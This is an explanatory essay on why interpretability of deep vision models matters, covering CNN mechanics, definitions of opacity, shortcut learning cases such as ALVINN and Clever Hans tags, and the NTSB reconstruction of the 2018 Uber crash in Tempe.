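# Why the interpretability of deep vision models matters for self-driving cars and criminal sentencing

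## What a deep vision model is and why it is called a black box

A deep vision model is a neural network with many layers that takes images as input. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose settings come from training on examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that an engineer wrote. Carmakers use deep vision models to pick out lanes, pedestrians and traffic lights in camera images. Police forces use them for face matching, which compares a face image with a database of faces. The best-known software in criminal sentencing uses questionnaires and criminal records, not images, to give the judge a risk score, an estimate of the chance that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again.

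Critics often call all of these systems black boxes and ask for interpretability, which roughly means that a person can understand why a system gives the outputs it does. How much sense this request makes for a vision model depends on how the model turns an image into an output.

### From pixels to a score

To a computer, a greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one for each pixel, with 0 for black and 1 for white, for example. A colour image is three such grids, for red, green and blue. The classic deep vision model, the convolutional neural network or CNN, processes these grids with filters, which are small squares of numbers. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes how a filter starts over the upper-left corner of the image and slides across and down. At each stop, the computer multiplies every number in the filter by the pixel under it, adds up the products and records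 the sum.

Here is a filter with three identical rows, next to a patch of image whose right column is white:

```
 filter          patch
-1  0  1        0  0  1
-1  0  1        0  0  1
-1  0  1        0  0  1
```

Each row gives (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, so the whole patch gives 3. On an evenly white patch, each row gives −1 + 0 + 1 = 0, so the sum is 0. With the white column on the left, the sum is −3. The filter therefore detects vertical edges where the image brightens from left to right. Engineers used to pick filters like this one by hand, but in a CNN the nine numbers start out random and training sets them.

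A 3×3 filter fits into an image of 32×32 pixels at 30 × 30 = 900 positions, so one filter turns the image into a new grid of 900 sums. A layer has many filters. M filters of width m contain M·m² learned numbers, according to *Lecture Notes* (2023), a text on network architectures. For 64 filters of 3×3 that makes 576, or 1,728 if the image is in colour, because each filter then needs a separate square for each of the three grids. (Strictly, the sliding operation is cross-correlation; a true convolution flips the filter first. Since training sets the numbers anyway, the flip makes no difference.)

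The network then usually replaces every negative sum with zero, or applies a similar nonlinear function. Without that step, any number of layers would collapse into one weighted sum. The next layer slides its own filters over the grids that the first layer produced. With 64 grids coming in, a single second-layer filter has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 numbers, and 64 such filters have 36,864. The network gets hard to read here because these numbers are weights on edges, or on whatever else the first-layer filters respond to after training, rather than on pixels. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes the usual result as a hierarchy of detectors that follows the make-up of objects in images, from edges and blobs through textures and parts to whole objects. But no engineer specifies this hierarchy, and nothing in the finished file labels a given unit as, for example, a wheel detector.

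The last layer produces the output, typically one score for each class. A network for street scenes might output 7.1 for "pedestrian" and 2.3 for "cyclist", so it predicts "pedestrian". A network that steers a car outputs a steering angle instead.

CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition*, a set of Stanford course notes, describes the whole network as one differentiable function from raw pixels to class scores. Training works because "differentiable" means a computer can calculate how the output would change if any learned number changed slightly. A loss function measures how far the scores are from the right answers on a batch of labelled images. If raising one filter number by 0.001 would raise the loss by 0.002, the slope is 2, and the training program lowers the number by a small multiple of the slope, perhaps 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. In symbols, w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w,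 where w is the learned number, L the loss and η the step size. The program updates every number in the network at once, then repeats this with new batches many thousands of times. This is called gradient descent. Engineers choose the layers, the images, the loss and the step size, but not the millions of numbers that training produces.

Vision transformers have joined or replaced CNNs in much current work. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and at every layer mixes information between the patches in proportions that depend on learned numbers and on the image itself. Like CNNs, vision transformers are opaque because gradient descent sets millions of numbers that carry no labels. *Deep Learning based Computer Vision Methods for Complex Traffic Environments Perception* (2022), a review, mentions a visualisation tool that researchers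 built to inspect the hidden parameters of vision transformers, which cannot be read directly.

### Secrecy and complexity

People use "black box" in two senses and often conflate them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, applies the term both to functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and to proprietary functions. The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, make much the same distinction between technical and deliberate opacity.

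A model can be a black box because it is secret or because it is too complex to follow, and either can be true without the other. If a company kept a three-line rule secret, the rule would be a black box to outsiders until a court ordered the company to disclose it. A CNN would still be a black box to everyone, even the university that published every number in it. A carmaker's driving network may well be both secret and too complex to follow.

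The sociologist Jenna Burrell identified a third source of opacity, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) lists as technical illiteracy, meaning that only specialists can understand the system. A 2016 post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions adopted Burrell's scheme, and its author admitted to having conflated the three sources. Technical illiteracy is an obstacle for a defendant or a crash victim, but an expert witness can explain the system to them. When the opacity comes from complexity, the expert can't understand the system either.

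In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) argue that the term "black box" is not quite right for neural networks. Researchers understand the mathematical operations and can look up any parameter, but they cannot connect millions of values to the concepts people care about, such as why a network mistook a cat for a dog. This correction seems fair, and it also tempers some stronger claims, such as the statement in *Deep Learning based Computer Vision Methods for Complex Traffic Environments Perception* that the behaviour of deep networks is "essentially unpredictable". A trained network ordinarily gives the same scores for the same image every time, and anyone who has the file can run it, but nobody can tell from the parameters alone how it will treat an image it has not been run on.

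Cofone and Strandburg argue that technical opacity is often an excuse. They say a developer can disclose the objective, training data and error rates of even the most complex model, and can choose how complex to make it, since a simpler one may perform nearly as well. Developers of vision models can make the same disclosures, but an investigator won't learn from the training data why a car braked for one particular shadow. The argument that developers can choose a simpler model is weaker for images. Rudin, who disputes the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, grants that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey of safety methods with many contributors from the car industry, report that neural networks remain the first choice for advanced automated driving because nothing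 else performs as well.

### Three tests of transparency

"Too complicated for any human" is vague, and Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, offers a way to sharpen it. Lipton distinguishes three things a person might be able to do with a transparent model:

- simulate it, that is, take the input and step through every calculation to the output in reasonable time;
- explain each part of it, meaning every input, parameter and calculation;
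- understand the training procedure well enough to know, for instance, that it will settle on a single solution.

Rudin's paper contains a model that does well on all of these. It is a rule list that predicts whether someone will face arrest within two years, and an algorithm named CORELS produced it from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest. Otherwise, if the person has more than three priors, predict arrest. Otherwise, predict no arrest. Anyone can simulate it: a woman of 30 with two priors falls through to the last line. Each condition is plain English. As for training, CORELS searches for the list that minimises

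(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules),

and it can establish that no other list built from the same conditions scores lower. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule earns its place only by cutting the error by at least one percentage point. On the Broward data the search took under a minute.

This does not make the list fair. It predicts that a 19-year-old man with a clean record will be arrested, but he and his lawyer can see exactly which line produced that prediction.

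To simulate only the first layer of the small CNN above on one 32×32 colour thumbnail, a person would have to carry out 900 × 1,728 = 1,555,200 multiplications, which would take 18 days at one per second without sleep. Some of the network's parts are easy to understand. The inputs are pixels, and some first-layer filters are as readable as the edge detector. But most of the 36,864 numbers in the next layer are not, and there may be dozens of layers after it. As for training, Lipton wrote that researchers do not understand why the optimisation methods for deep networks work and cannot guarantee beforehand that they will work on a new problem. Ten years later, *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this gap "learning opacity", distinguishes it from the opacity of a finished model's predictions, and finds that a thorough conceptual analysis of its sources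 has been lacking.

Older kinds of model can be opaque too. A linear model multiplies each input by one number and adds up the results. Rudner and Toner give the example of predicting a salary from age and years of schooling, and with only those two inputs the model is as clear as the rule list. With ten thousand inputs, nobody can hold it in mind. Lipton says that a large enough linear model, an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. To match a network's accuracy, linear models also tend to need heavily processed inputs, and then their individual parts stop making sense. Even a readable weight can mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and infancy. However large a linear model is, though, mathematicians can still analyse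 its training procedure.

Lipton adds that human beings fail all three tests. Nobody simulates a driver's or a judge's brain. People explain their decisions afterwards, in words, and the process that produces the explanation may be separate from the one that produced the decision.

### What it means to understand a model

That observation makes it hard to demand full transparency from every machine, and is one reason definitions of interpretability differ so much. *Contextual Semantic Interpretability* (2020) repeats a common one, that a system is interpretable if a human can understand its operations. This doesn't specify which human, or how much they must understand. Rudin holds that there can be no all-purpose definition, and Lipton holds that any claim about interpretability must specify which definition it uses. A workable compromise is to define **interpretability** as the degree to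 which a person can understand why a model gives its outputs, well enough for a stated purpose. Rudner and Toner describe a simplified aircraft autopilot that runs on rules such as "if the nose drops, lift it". If the plane pitches up, an engineer can find out why by looking back for the rule that fired. For that purpose the system is highly interpretable, even if no passenger could follow it.

A **post-hoc explanation** is an account of a model's decision that a separate method produces after the model has been trained. In *Analyzing Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks*, Saini and Papalexakis (2020) showed new pictures to a trained CNN that sorts small pictures into a hundred classes, and recorded how strongly its internal units responded. They then used matrix factorisation (writing a large table as the product of smaller ones) to group pictures, units and pixels that went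 together, and many of the groups matched recognisable categories. Post-hoc methods are attractive because they leave the network unchanged and so don't reduce its accuracy. The weakness is that units and pictures can go together even if the apparent category didn't cause any particular answer.

A model is **interpretable by design** if it computes its output in steps that a person can follow. The CORELS list is the clearest case, because the printed rules are the whole model. It is harder to say what the steps should be for images, though Rudin argues that developers can build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy.

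An explanation is **faithful** if it reports what caused the output, not just if it sounds right. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained a network to steer from camera images and to highlight the regions that might have influenced the steering. Only some of the highlighted regions did influence it, so Kim and Canny added a step that filters out the others. Before filtering, a passenger might have seen a highlight on a plausible object that had no effect on the steering.

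Rudin argues that no post-hoc explanation can be completely faithful, because one that was would equal the original model and make the original unnecessary. That is right about explanations that claim to stand in for the whole model, but it doesn't rule out smaller claims. For example, "Blanking out this road sign leaves the steering angle unchanged" can be true of a network that nobody understands. The danger, which *Contextual Semantic Interpretability* also points out, is that people mistake a partial explanation for a full one and get a false sense of transparency.

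### The argument in five premises

Saini and Papalexakis open their paper with self-driving cars, the need to debug networks and the growth of regulation. Rudner and Toner stress that many laws and institutions assume a person can ask for the reasons behind a decision. Put together, worries like these make up an argument that one meets all over the field, usually in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it has five premises:

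1. Deep vision models are opaque. Their outputs depend on millions of learned numbers that nobody chose one by one and nobody can follow.
2. Opacity makes the models hard to tune. An engineer who sees a wrong output cannot tell which part to change, or what else the change will affect.
3. Opacity hides unsafe behaviour. A car may have a dangerous habit that comes to light only when it meets the wrong scene.
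4. Opacity hides unfair treatment and blocks challenge. A person whom a system harms cannot find out why, and so cannot dispute the reason.
5. Some kinds of interpretability remedy these problems, at least in part.

The conclusion is that interpretability matters wherever such systems drive cars or affect someone's liberty.

The first premise proves little by itself. People rely on plenty of things they don't understand, and *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* describes a view on which nobody needs to know the inner workings of a black box to establish that it is reliable. Lipton similarly notes that if trust just means confidence that a model performs well, a sufficiently accurate model deserves trust and interpretability serves no purpose. But Lipton argues that people demand interpretability when test scores miss something they care about. A hiring algorithm, for example, should be ethical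 and legal as well as accurate, and no one knows how to write ethics into the score. For cars, test scores mostly miss the scenes that no test contains. Houben and colleagues observe that training data cannot realistically capture every situation, and that developers use a network because they cannot specify in detail what a pedestrian looks like. For courts, test scores miss the individual case, because a low average error rate cannot settle a defendant's claim that his own score is wrong. Premises 2 to 4 are claims that measurement leaves such gaps and that opacity keeps people from closing them. They could be true for one kind of system and false for another.

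The sentencing tools in dispute are not vision models. COMPAS, the most contested of them, scores survey answers and records. Rudin classes it as a black box because it is proprietary, but adds that its documentation suggests people could interpret the model if they were allowed to see it. Unlike a CNN, which is hard to interpret because it contains millions of numbers, COMPAS is opaque because it is secret, and publishing it could fix that. Vision models enter criminal justice mainly through face matching, where disclosure would help less, because a defendant who obtained the full network would receive a file of numbers.

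## Why an opaque network is hard to tune and debug

The second premise is that nobody can tell what to change in an opaque model or what side effects a change will have. Engineers usually change the network's layout, the training images or the training procedure and then retrain the model. They rarely edit individual learned numbers. The premise is therefore about whether they can choose those changes well without knowing what the network has learned.

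### Redesigning a network after looking inside

In 2012 a CNN by Krizhevsky and colleagues, now usually called AlexNet, won a competition on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Its top-5 error rate, the share of photographs for which the right label was missing from its five best guesses, was 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wrote that there was still little insight into why such networks performed so well, and that without it, developing better ones came down to trial and error. *A Survey of the Recent Architectures of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) similarly describes work on CNNs before 2013 as "hit-and-trial".

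Zeiler and Fergus wanted to see which patterns in an image made a given part of AlexNet respond. They ran an image through the network, picked one response, set all the others in that layer to zero, and worked backwards to the pixels. AlexNet uses max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region of a grid, so they recorded where those values came from. At each layer on the way back, they returned the pooled values to their original positions, replaced negative values with zero, and applied the layer's filters in reverse. This produced a picture of the pixel patterns that had caused the chosen response. They did this for the nine strongest responses of each feature map, the grid of values that one filter produces. One map in the fifth layer responded to nine patches of photographs that seemed to have little in common, but the pictures showed that it was responding to the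 grass in the background.

When they applied the method to AlexNet's design, they saw two faults. The first-layer filters picked up very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between. The second layer contained aliasing, false patterns that appear when samples are too far apart for the detail in an image. AlexNet's first-layer filters were 11×11 pixels and moved four pixels at a time. Zeiler and Fergus cut the filters to 7×7 and the step, or stride, to two pixels, so that each filter stopped at roughly four times as many positions. These are their results on the validation images, which they kept out of training:

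| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's design, retrained by Zeiler and Fergus | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Revised design | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| Revised design with wider middle layers | 37.5% | 16.0% |

This is good evidence that looking inside a network can suggest a useful change, but the smaller filters and stride may not account for the whole 1.6-point gain. The revised network also has dense connections in its third, fourth and fifth layers, where AlexNet had sparse ones because Krizhevsky's team had split it across two graphics cards. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. Zeiler and Fergus gained another half point by widening the middle layers, but they didn't cite any fault visible in the pictures as a reason for doing so.

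Their other experiments support the premise's claim about side effects. When they removed two middle layers from AlexNet's design and retrained it, the top-5 error rose by 4.0 points. Removing the two large layers near the output instead raised it by 4.3. Removing all four raised it by 32 points, far more than the sum of the separate increases, which is about 8. Each trial required training a network from scratch, which took around 12 days for their main model on their hardware.

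*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reports that the method fails to produce sharp, recognisable pictures for the higher layers of networks that lack max pooling. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) objects that interpreting such pictures is subjective and is typically done by the people who invented the method. The lower error rate partly answers that objection here, because it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a picture.

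### Why test accuracy misses a shortcut

Zeiler and Fergus could measure the error they were trying to lower, but debugging is harder when the error rate looks fine. This can happen when a network relies on a **shortcut**, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no reliable link to it in the world. Researchers often call this reliance the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic. As *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to small, unintended cues in its handler's posture and expression.

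Suppose a test set has 500 photographs of horses and 500 of other things, and a photographer's tag appears on 475 of the horse pictures and 25 of the others. One model uses the animal's appearance and classifies 95% of each group correctly. Another uses only the tag, answering "horse" whenever it is present. It classifies 475 pictures in each group correctly, so it also scores 95%. On new photographs without tags, half of them of horses, the first model still scores 95%, while the second scores 50% because it never answers "horse".

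The company could not have discovered the problem from the test, because the test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures and had the same tags. A bigger test set from that source would give the same two scores. Engineers normally guard against overfitting, where a model fits peculiarities of its training examples and so does worse on new ones, but a shortcut leaves no such gap between the scores. *Current cancer driver variant predictors learn to recognize driver genes* makes the same point about genetics, where a confounder can raise the training and test scores together. Houben and colleagues trace the wider problem to the classical machine learning assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution and that the model will operate under those conditions too.

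An engineer can catch the tag model without looking inside it by testing it on the 50 exceptions, which are the 25 horses without tags and the 25 other pictures with tags. The tag model gets all of these wrong, while the model that relies on the animal should still get about 95% right. But the engineer has to suspect the tag first, and a photograph has many features she might suspect.

The best-known example of a shortcut comes from the 2016 paper that introduced the explanation method LIME. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. They made it bad on purpose, to test whether explanations would help people notice, so the example isn't evidence of how often shortcuts arise by accident.

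### The network that steered by the grass

A much older case arose unintentionally, in a vehicle. *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (Pomerleau, 1992) describes ALVINN, a network that learned to steer from examples of a person driving. Pomerleau trained one version on about two miles of a four-lane divided highway. It then drove the vehicle for about four miles, until it reached a bridge with concrete barriers along the edge and swerved so sharply that the safety driver had to intervene.

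The training stretch always had grass to the left of the road. In the camera image, the grass formed a dark triangle in the upper left corner that grew as the vehicle drifted left. The triangle's size was therefore a good guide to how far to steer right, and the network came to depend on it. The bridge had no grass, and Pomerleau measured the effect on 180 test images, 32 of which showed a guardrail in its place. The average steering error, which is the difference in curvature between the network's path and the human driver's, more than doubled on those 32 images.

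Pomerleau could explain the fault because the network was tiny. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network* describes an input of 30×32 pixels, five hidden units and 30 outputs for different steering directions. The highway version had four hidden units, so it had (960 × 4) + (4 × 30) = 3,960 weights. Pomerleau drew the weights from the image to each hidden unit as a grid of light and dark squares. The large weights were in the upper corners, while the centre and bottom of the image, including most of the road, had little effect on the steering.

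Pomerleau first tried to fix the problem by adding random speckle to the training images, a common way to stop a network from relying on quirks of its training data. He tested several strengths of speckle, and every network trained this way steered worse than the original. The speckle hid the thin lane markings but left the big patch of grass visible, so the networks relied even more on the shortcut.

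In his second attempt, he used what he had learned about the fault. In three out of four presentations of a training image, he altered one patch, usually towards the upper corners, by recolouring something already there or adding a new object. He used the weights of the hidden units to shape the new objects so that they would disturb the network as much as possible. The retrained network relied mainly on the line at the left edge of the lane, and it steered about as well on the guardrail images as on the rest. Its best run on the same highway was 21.2 miles, ending when the width of the road changed.

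Pomerleau also considered training on more road, and his argument against it applies to much larger systems. To illustrate his reasoning with invented numbers, suppose steering by the grass gives an error of 1 on 99% of images and 20 on the 1% that show bridges. The average error is 0.99 + 0.20 = 1.19. If steering by the lane markings gives an error of 1.5 on every image, a training program that minimises the average error will produce a network that steers by the grass, even with bridges in the data. A heavier penalty for large errors might help, but human drivers occasionally steer badly, and the network would then learn their mistakes too. The penalty also wouldn't help with a kind of obstacle that never appeared in training.

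Scientific American's 2016 article *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* tells the story a little differently. It places the swerve on city streets and reports that Pomerleau found the cause only after extensive tests of how the network responded to various visual stimuli. If so, this famous black-box story is partly a success for testing from the outside. The thesis contains evidence from both the weights and the guardrail test, and it also describes a case in which the weights were not enough. Pomerleau trained another network on a road with no left turns, and its weight diagram showed nothing obviously wrong. But when he fed it roads at systematically varied positions and angles and recorded the output for the correct direction, he could see at once that it would fail on left turns. He knew to vary the road's position and angle because those are what matter for steering, but he expected useful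 dimensions of this kind to be harder to find for other tasks.

### Tags, padding and X-ray labels

Pomerleau learned of the fault from a near-crash. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) looked for shortcuts in models that seemed to be working. They compared two classifiers with excellent test scores, using a standard set of 9,963 photographs. For each decision they computed a heat map, which divides the output score among the pixels. On some horse pictures, one model's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the other's highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

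The team then tested the idea directly, which matters because heat maps can be unreliable. They cut the tag out of horse pictures, and the model's confidence in "horse" dropped sharply. They pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, and the model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

The model that relied on the tag was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind that is not a deep network, so people who cite this case as a warning about deep learning have picked the wrong model. The deep network relied on the horse, and cutting out the tag barely affected it. But it had learned a different shortcut, which was to treat blue padding at the edges of an image as a sign of an aeroplane. The network accepted only square images, so the software padded the others, and for aeroplanes the padding was usually plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they went through the heat maps by hand,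 and found it only after a program had sorted the maps into clusters, one for each apparent strategy.

Both of these models had learned from labelled pictures. Developers now often add a small classifier to a foundation model, which is a large network that someone else has trained without task labels, for example by matching images to captions. A shortcut in the foundation model can then spread to every system built on it. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) studies this risk. Nature Machine Intelligence published it in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

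In their main experiment, Kauffmann and colleagues imitated the early months of the pandemic, when X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce. They combined 2,597 older chest X-rays without COVID from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 X-rays, some with COVID and some without, from a collection on GitHub. They then trained a classifier on top of PubMedCLIP, a medical foundation model. Its accuracy on the test set, averaged between COVID and non-COVID images, was 88.6%. It got every NIH image right, but on the GitHub images its average accuracy was 75.2%, and it misclassified 40% of the patients without COVID as having it. To find out why, they traced the similarity that PubMedCLIP assigned to pairs of COVID images back to regions in each image, and found that much of it came from text printed on the X-rays.

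They found similar behaviour in general-purpose models. A classifier built on CLIP, a foundation model that OpenAI trained on images and captions, sorted eight kinds of truck with 85.0% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 80.5% when the researchers inserted the same logo into every picture. Two other foundation models focused on people in pictures of fish. When the researchers tested them only on pictures with people, balanced across the kinds of fish, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for one and from 83.1% to 75.6% for the other. The accuracy of an ordinary network trained with labels generally changed less. These losses are moderate, and they don't measure how much accuracy a typical user would lose, because the researchers chose the conditions to expose the shortcuts.

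The last case was a detector of manufacturing defects, which compares each product photograph with photographs of defect-free products. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the images, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, because it had been relying on fine-grained noise that the better method removed. Kauffmann and colleagues present their results as the first to show that such effects are widespread in learning without labels, though *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported them in every anomaly detector it examined.

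Even a readable model can have shortcuts, because they come from the data and the way a model learns. The defect detector just adds up the squared pixel differences from the nearest defect-free examples, yet its dependence on noise was not obvious from the formula. Opacity makes shortcuts harder to find, because an engineer can't list what the model depends on and remove what doesn't belong.

### Progress by trial and error

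The obvious objection is that vision models have improved enormously while nobody understood them in any detail, mostly through more data, more computing power and constant testing on benchmarks. Zeiler and Fergus credit the revival of CNNs to larger training sets, fast graphics processors and better ways to prevent overfitting. AlexNet beat its nearest rival by almost ten points before anyone had inspected it as they did, and their inspection then added at most 1.6 points. Entrants in the 2013 competition soon overtook their best result. Houben and colleagues, who are mostly concerned with what can go wrong, still say that, as a rule of thumb, more training data leads to better performance. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher, told Scientific American that scientists shouldn't worry too much about the black box, since they trust their own brains without knowing how they work.

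I think the objection defeats the broad version of the premise. If "tune" means raising a score on an existing test, opacity makes the work slower and more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

 

The objection is much weaker against a narrower claim about faults that the test doesn't cover. ALVINN steered well on its own kind of road, the tag reader had excellent test scores, and the COVID classifier reached 88.6%. More tuning against those same scores would have kept the shortcuts and might have strengthened them. Outside testing can expose such a fault, as Pomerleau's guardrail images did, but only once someone has thought of the right test. Pomerleau had a clue because ALVINN had swerved at a bridge. Kauffmann and colleagues could have found the 40% without any explanation method by splitting their X-rays by source, provided that they knew the sources and thought to compare them. Tracing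 the similarities pointed to the printed text as something to check, without requiring them to know the sources or think of comparing them.

The premise also partly holds for repairs. Pomerleau's speckle was a reasonable, standard remedy, but it made the steering worse for a reason he could see only after he knew about the grass. His network had under 4,000 weights, while a modern one has millions. Even a partial account of what a network relies on can save an engineer from choosing the next remedy blindly. It doesn't guarantee that she will find every fault, as the blue padding shows, and she still has to retrain the network and test it again.

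## How opacity affects safety in self-driving cars

The third premise is that opacity hides unsafe behaviour until a car meets a scene that triggers it. Pomerleau's highway network, which steered by the grass beside the road and failed at a bridge, is an example, but it was a small research system with a safety driver. Modern cars use far larger networks and are tested far more. Their makers organise the software in two quite different ways, and the choice affects what anyone can find out after a crash.

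### Separate stages or one network

The older approach to self-driving divides the task into four stages. Perception turns sensor readings into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a speed. Prediction estimates where each object will go in the next few seconds. In planning, the **planner** chooses a path for the car. Control works out how much to steer, brake or accelerate to follow the path. Each stage passes the next one output that a person can read, such as "cyclist, 40 metres ahead, moving at 5 metres per second, will stay in the left lane".

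In **end-to-end driving**, a single trained network turns sensor input into a path, without separately built stages. Engineers usually train it on recordings of human driving. The design is attractive because it doesn't reduce the scene to a hand-built list of object types, positions and speeds. The network can therefore learn to use information that such a list would leave out, such as a pedestrian's glance over her shoulder.

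Suppose a car brakes too late for a cyclist. If the car has separate stages and keeps a log, an investigator can check whether perception missed the cyclist, prediction put him in the wrong lane, the planner left too little room or the brakes responded slowly. Each fault needs a different repair. If the car uses an end-to-end network, the investigator has the video, the path the network produced and, if the company cooperates, the network itself. She can run the network again on the same video with the cyclist painted out. If the path stays the same, the cyclist had no influence on it. But she still doesn't know whether the network failed to detect him or detected him and misjudged his speed, and it may not have separate steps for detecting him and estimating his speed.

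Even an end-to-end network can be made to produce extra outputs, such as a list of nearby cars for the driver's screen. But the car's path need not depend on them, so a cyclist could appear on the screen and have no effect on the steering. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reprints the release notes for Tesla's latest driving software, which describe a new display that replaces "all of the explicit model signals" with a single generated picture. Tesla promises that drivers will see what the car is planning to do. That may well help them, but the notes don't explain how the picture relates to the computation that steers the car, or what the car stores for an investigator.

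A self-driving car whose software is split into separate stages can still have an opaque network in any of them. The log then contains that stage's output, but not the reason for it.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV running Uber's own driving system, with an operator in the driver's seat. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes.

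Uber's system had separate stages for perception and prediction. It used eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The perception stage classed each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". The prediction stage then estimated the object's path from a goal typical of that class and the object's tracking history (the positions where the system had already detected it). If the system classed an object in a traffic lane as a vehicle, for example, it normally assigned the object the goal of following the lane.

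Two rules in the prediction stage mattered a great deal. The system discarded an object's tracking history whenever the object's class changed, and it treated objects in the class "other" as standing still because they had no goal. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either, but the system could use their measured speed to predict a crossing as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

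It never once classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. This is what the system logged:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and the left lane |
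| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

Each time the system changed how it classified Herzberg, it was left with only one position for her, and it needed at least two to calculate her speed. After almost every change, it predicted that she would stay where she was, although she was walking across the road the whole time. When a classification lasted long enough for a history of positions to build up, the system applied its goal for a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the next lane, parallel to the SUV. Both predictions kept her out of the SUV's lane, so the SUV continued at about 44 miles per hour.

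At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the pedestrian to the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the system registered an emergency. This triggered a third rule, a one-second pause that Uber's engineers called action suppression. They had added it because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During the pause, the system checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over, but it didn't alert her.

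After the pause, the system would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision without exceeding 7 metres per second squared, a rate it had to build up to gradually. When the pause began, the SUV was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and, based on the logged speeds, was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Stopping from speed v in distance d takes a deceleration of v²/2d, so the SUV needed 19.3²/44, or about 8.5 metres per second squared. That was over the system's limit, but slightly less than the roughly 9 that Tempe police calculated the SUV could reach on that road. So when the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 miles per hour.

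By the same arithmetic, the SUV could have stopped in time if the system had made a correct prediction earlier. At 2.6 seconds before impact, it was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in roughly 42 metres without exceeding its braking limits.

Investigators could reconstruct all this because the stages logged outputs in terms that people use, and because Uber handed over the data with a playback. Uber's engineers could also see from the log what to repair. They made the system keep an object's tracking history when its class changes, let it predict that a pedestrian will cross outside a crosswalk, phased out the one-second pause, and allowed emergency braking even when it can only make a crash less severe. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact.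 That was the company's own estimate, but each change addresses a specific problem recorded in the log.

The Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg is weaker evidence that interpretability matters for safety than people often assume. The faults that mattered most were rules that engineers had written. Anyone at Uber could have read them and worked out, without interpreting a neural network, that the system might handle a person with a bicycle badly. Uber's test fleet had covered that route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks. Readable rules didn't protect Herzberg because the company had no adequate process for reviewing them and asking what could go wrong.

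The explanation is incomplete where the system was hard to interpret. The log records that the lidar classification changed from "other" to "vehicle" and back, but not what in the data caused the changes. The NTSB says only that the design didn't consider jaywalkers and that identifying objects is challenging for any automated system. Every classification in the log came from radar or lidar, so strictly speaking, this part of the case isn't about a deep vision model. Herzberg becomes visible on the recording from the system's forward camera only about 2 seconds before impact.

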